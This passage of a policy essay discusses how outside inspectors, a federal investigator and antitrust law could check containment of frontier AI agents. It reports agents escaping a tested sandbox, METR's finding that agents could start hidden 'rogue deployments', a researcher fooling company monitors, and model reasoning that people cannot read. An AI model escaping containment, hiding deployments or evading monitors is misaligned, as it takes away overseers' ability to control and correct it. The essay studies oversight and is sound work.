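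The investigators partly conceded this. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This influence is more worrying than the redactions they flagged, because readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

Another complaint is about personal ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to test their models. Both points are fair, and a public authority would also struggle to find experts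 without such ties.

Even so, these limited visits corrected the early belief about the agents' motive, though they could not establish whether OpenAI's later tests were safe.

Giving outsiders regular access might work better than having them visit after an accident. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, in what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes as a pilot exercise. METR concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. METR published this in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders had identified the general danger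 before the attack, although nobody had found the particular vulnerability.

METR wants to assess a whole company periodically instead of one model at its release. This is better for containment because it also covers models that the company never releases. Outsiders can also test a company's monitors. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses.

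### An investigator with a right of entry

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. Companies would have to preserve their records. To protect companies, the body could open an investigation only after a defined trigger, and would have to limit it to that incident and keep certain information confidential.

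This would fix the worst features of the August investigation, because the company would no longer choose the dates or the questions. It could also make companies more willing to talk. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk of admitting a mistake. But the NTSB only recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. An investigator of AI incidents would also need a regulator to act on its findings.

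Congress can also investigate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began an inquiry into the breach in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Altman then declined an invitation to testify at a hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A committee can issue subpoenas, but it has no permanent engineering staff to read a million log entries.

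California may be the first to establish outside checks. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the state has enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments. The White House prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and OpenAI's new scheme for reporting incidents publicly is voluntary.

Access to transcripts will be less useful if models stop reasoning in language that people can read. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, was asked how soon AI systems might communicate in a form people could not clearly interpret. He replied "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened a year earlier. Researchers had found that an OpenAI model's reasoning was partly not in English, and they could not fully understand it. METR's assessment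 in early 2026 was more hopeful, finding that the most advanced models still needed readable reasoning for hard tasks.

People who doubt the value of outside inspection should reconsider if investigators with a legal right of entry and the freedom to publish repeatedly find serious faults that companies missed. Supporters should reconsider if victims or whistleblowers keep revealing faults that such investigators overlooked.

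### What an inspector could verify

Some containment rules are much easier to check than others. An inspector can check an air gap by looking for cables and radio equipment, then coming back unannounced. Checking that a sandbox is "secure" requires judging complicated software. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped in July, so an inspector might well have approved it too. But an inspector would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection by sending one request from inside the test environment.

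| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network configuration | Whether a sandbox has a route to the internet that day | Unknown flaws in permitted services, and later changes |
| Logs | What agents did and where data went | Actions that nobody recorded, or that an agent disguised |
| Chip counts | Whether a site could carry out a large training run | What the chips are calculating, and chips at undeclared sites |
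| Power use | Whether a large data centre exists and how busy it is | Small projects, and the difference between training a model and serving customers |

The last two kinds of evidence suit limits on training better than rules about sandboxes. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's older H100. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would take 100 days on:

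10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

These would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ calculations, would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, roughly the power used by 300 American homes. An inspector looking for unusual power use could easily miss it. Testing a finished model can take even less equipment.

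Researchers have worked out ways to monitor a data centre without watching every calculation. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run and use it to show inspectors how the run produced those weights. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

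Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had done undeclared training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

Sampling is much less effective for containment, which can fail through a single connection. If one sandbox in 10,000 had a route to the internet, a random check of 300 would find it only 3% of the time. A better rule would require an automatic test of every sandbox before each run, with the results sent straight to the authority. Inspectors could then concentrate on checking that nobody had rigged the test.

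*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another's large AI projects. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Much of the hardware still needs research, but whistleblowers could help now.

Inspection creates a security risk, because an authority that held every leading developer's secrets would be a tempting target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had earlier in the year stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining records at the company's site and taking away only their conclusions.

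A realistic trial could settle much of this argument. A developer could secretly open a few connections and start an undeclared test, then let inspectors look for them. If inspectors found nearly all of them over several trials, it would be hard to argue that containment rules can't be verified. If they missed most, an authority should require air gaps for the most dangerous tests, or forbid those tests, instead of certifying sandboxes it can't judge.

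### Developers outside the rules

Rules for a few leading companies would not cover models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap in cybersecurity is more relevant here, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in October.

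Whoever downloads an open model decides what it can connect to, and the developer can't take it back. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If open models stay six to seven months behind in cyber ability, anyone could have a model with similar hacking skills around the turn of the year. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

Raschka's comparison weakens the case for relying on rules for a few companies, but such rules would still help. It covered models that the public can use, while the leading companies also have stronger ones that they have not released. These unreleased models most need containment during testing, and only a few companies have them. A rule that bound just those companies would cover most of the most dangerous tests for some months, which would give everyone else time to repair their systems.

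How long the lead lasts also depends on how much the rule slows the leaders. Suppose rivals are six months behind and progress at their usual speed. If a rule halves the leaders' speed, the gap closes by half a month each month, and the rivals catch up in a year. If secure testing slows the leaders by only 10%, catching up takes five years. Rivals who learn from the leaders' models would probably slow down too, so catching up may take longer. It is therefore much easier to require containment of a few companies than to require a pause.

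The senators at the September hearing tended to treat the two as one question. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if the United States paused, China would not. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that the United States would be at a competitive disadvantage if China did not adopt similar limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which strictly controls its internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

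Gallego's argument is good but limited. The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep agents under control, and its 2026 measures already require ethical review of some AI research. But it could contain agents at home while racing to build better ones, and do both without letting foreign inspectors in. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, but neither step committed it to inspections.

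In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that safety talks with Beijing were possible. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely.

If open models came within a few weeks of closed ones in cyber ability, or overtook them, rules for a few closed companies would lose most of their value. Even one successful joint inspection of a Chinese test facility, however, would be a good reason to stop assuming that China will reject any shared rule. A Chinese developer's report of an incident like OpenAI's would be weaker evidence, but still useful.

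### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

Companies could also agree on limits without waiting for an authority, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

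The suit looks weak if it relies only on public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors' similar behaviour is not enough without facts that suggest an actual agreement. Each company may also decide on its own to slow down. But a signed pacing agreement of the kind Altman and Brockman proposed in November would provide the agreement the suit lacks.

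Companies that agree to hold back better models for safety's sake might violate antitrust law, even if their intentions are good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The companies' argument would closely resemble the society's. Telling a rival about a flaw in a sandbox is much safer legally, because it doesn't limit what either company sells.

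A White House official told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want" and have every right to "throttle their models". Each company can throttle its own models, but the subscribers say it is illegal for the companies to agree to do so together, and an official's encouragement doesn't protect them from a lawsuit.

Formal guidance from regulators would help more, and most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed it, though they opposed an exemption. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies what the government would leave alone, but guidance can't stop private customers from suing. A law could prevent those suits, either by creating a narrow exemption or by imposing the same containment rule on every developer. A uniform rule is simpler, because companies that separately obey a law have not made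 an agreement with one another.

Little in the law seems to prevent companies from sharing information about sandbox failures now. If the court dismissed the suit and companies still refused to discuss common safeguards, antitrust law would look more like an excuse than an obstacle. The case for an antitrust waiver would be much stronger if a court allowed a suit against companies whose only agreement was to test their models offline.
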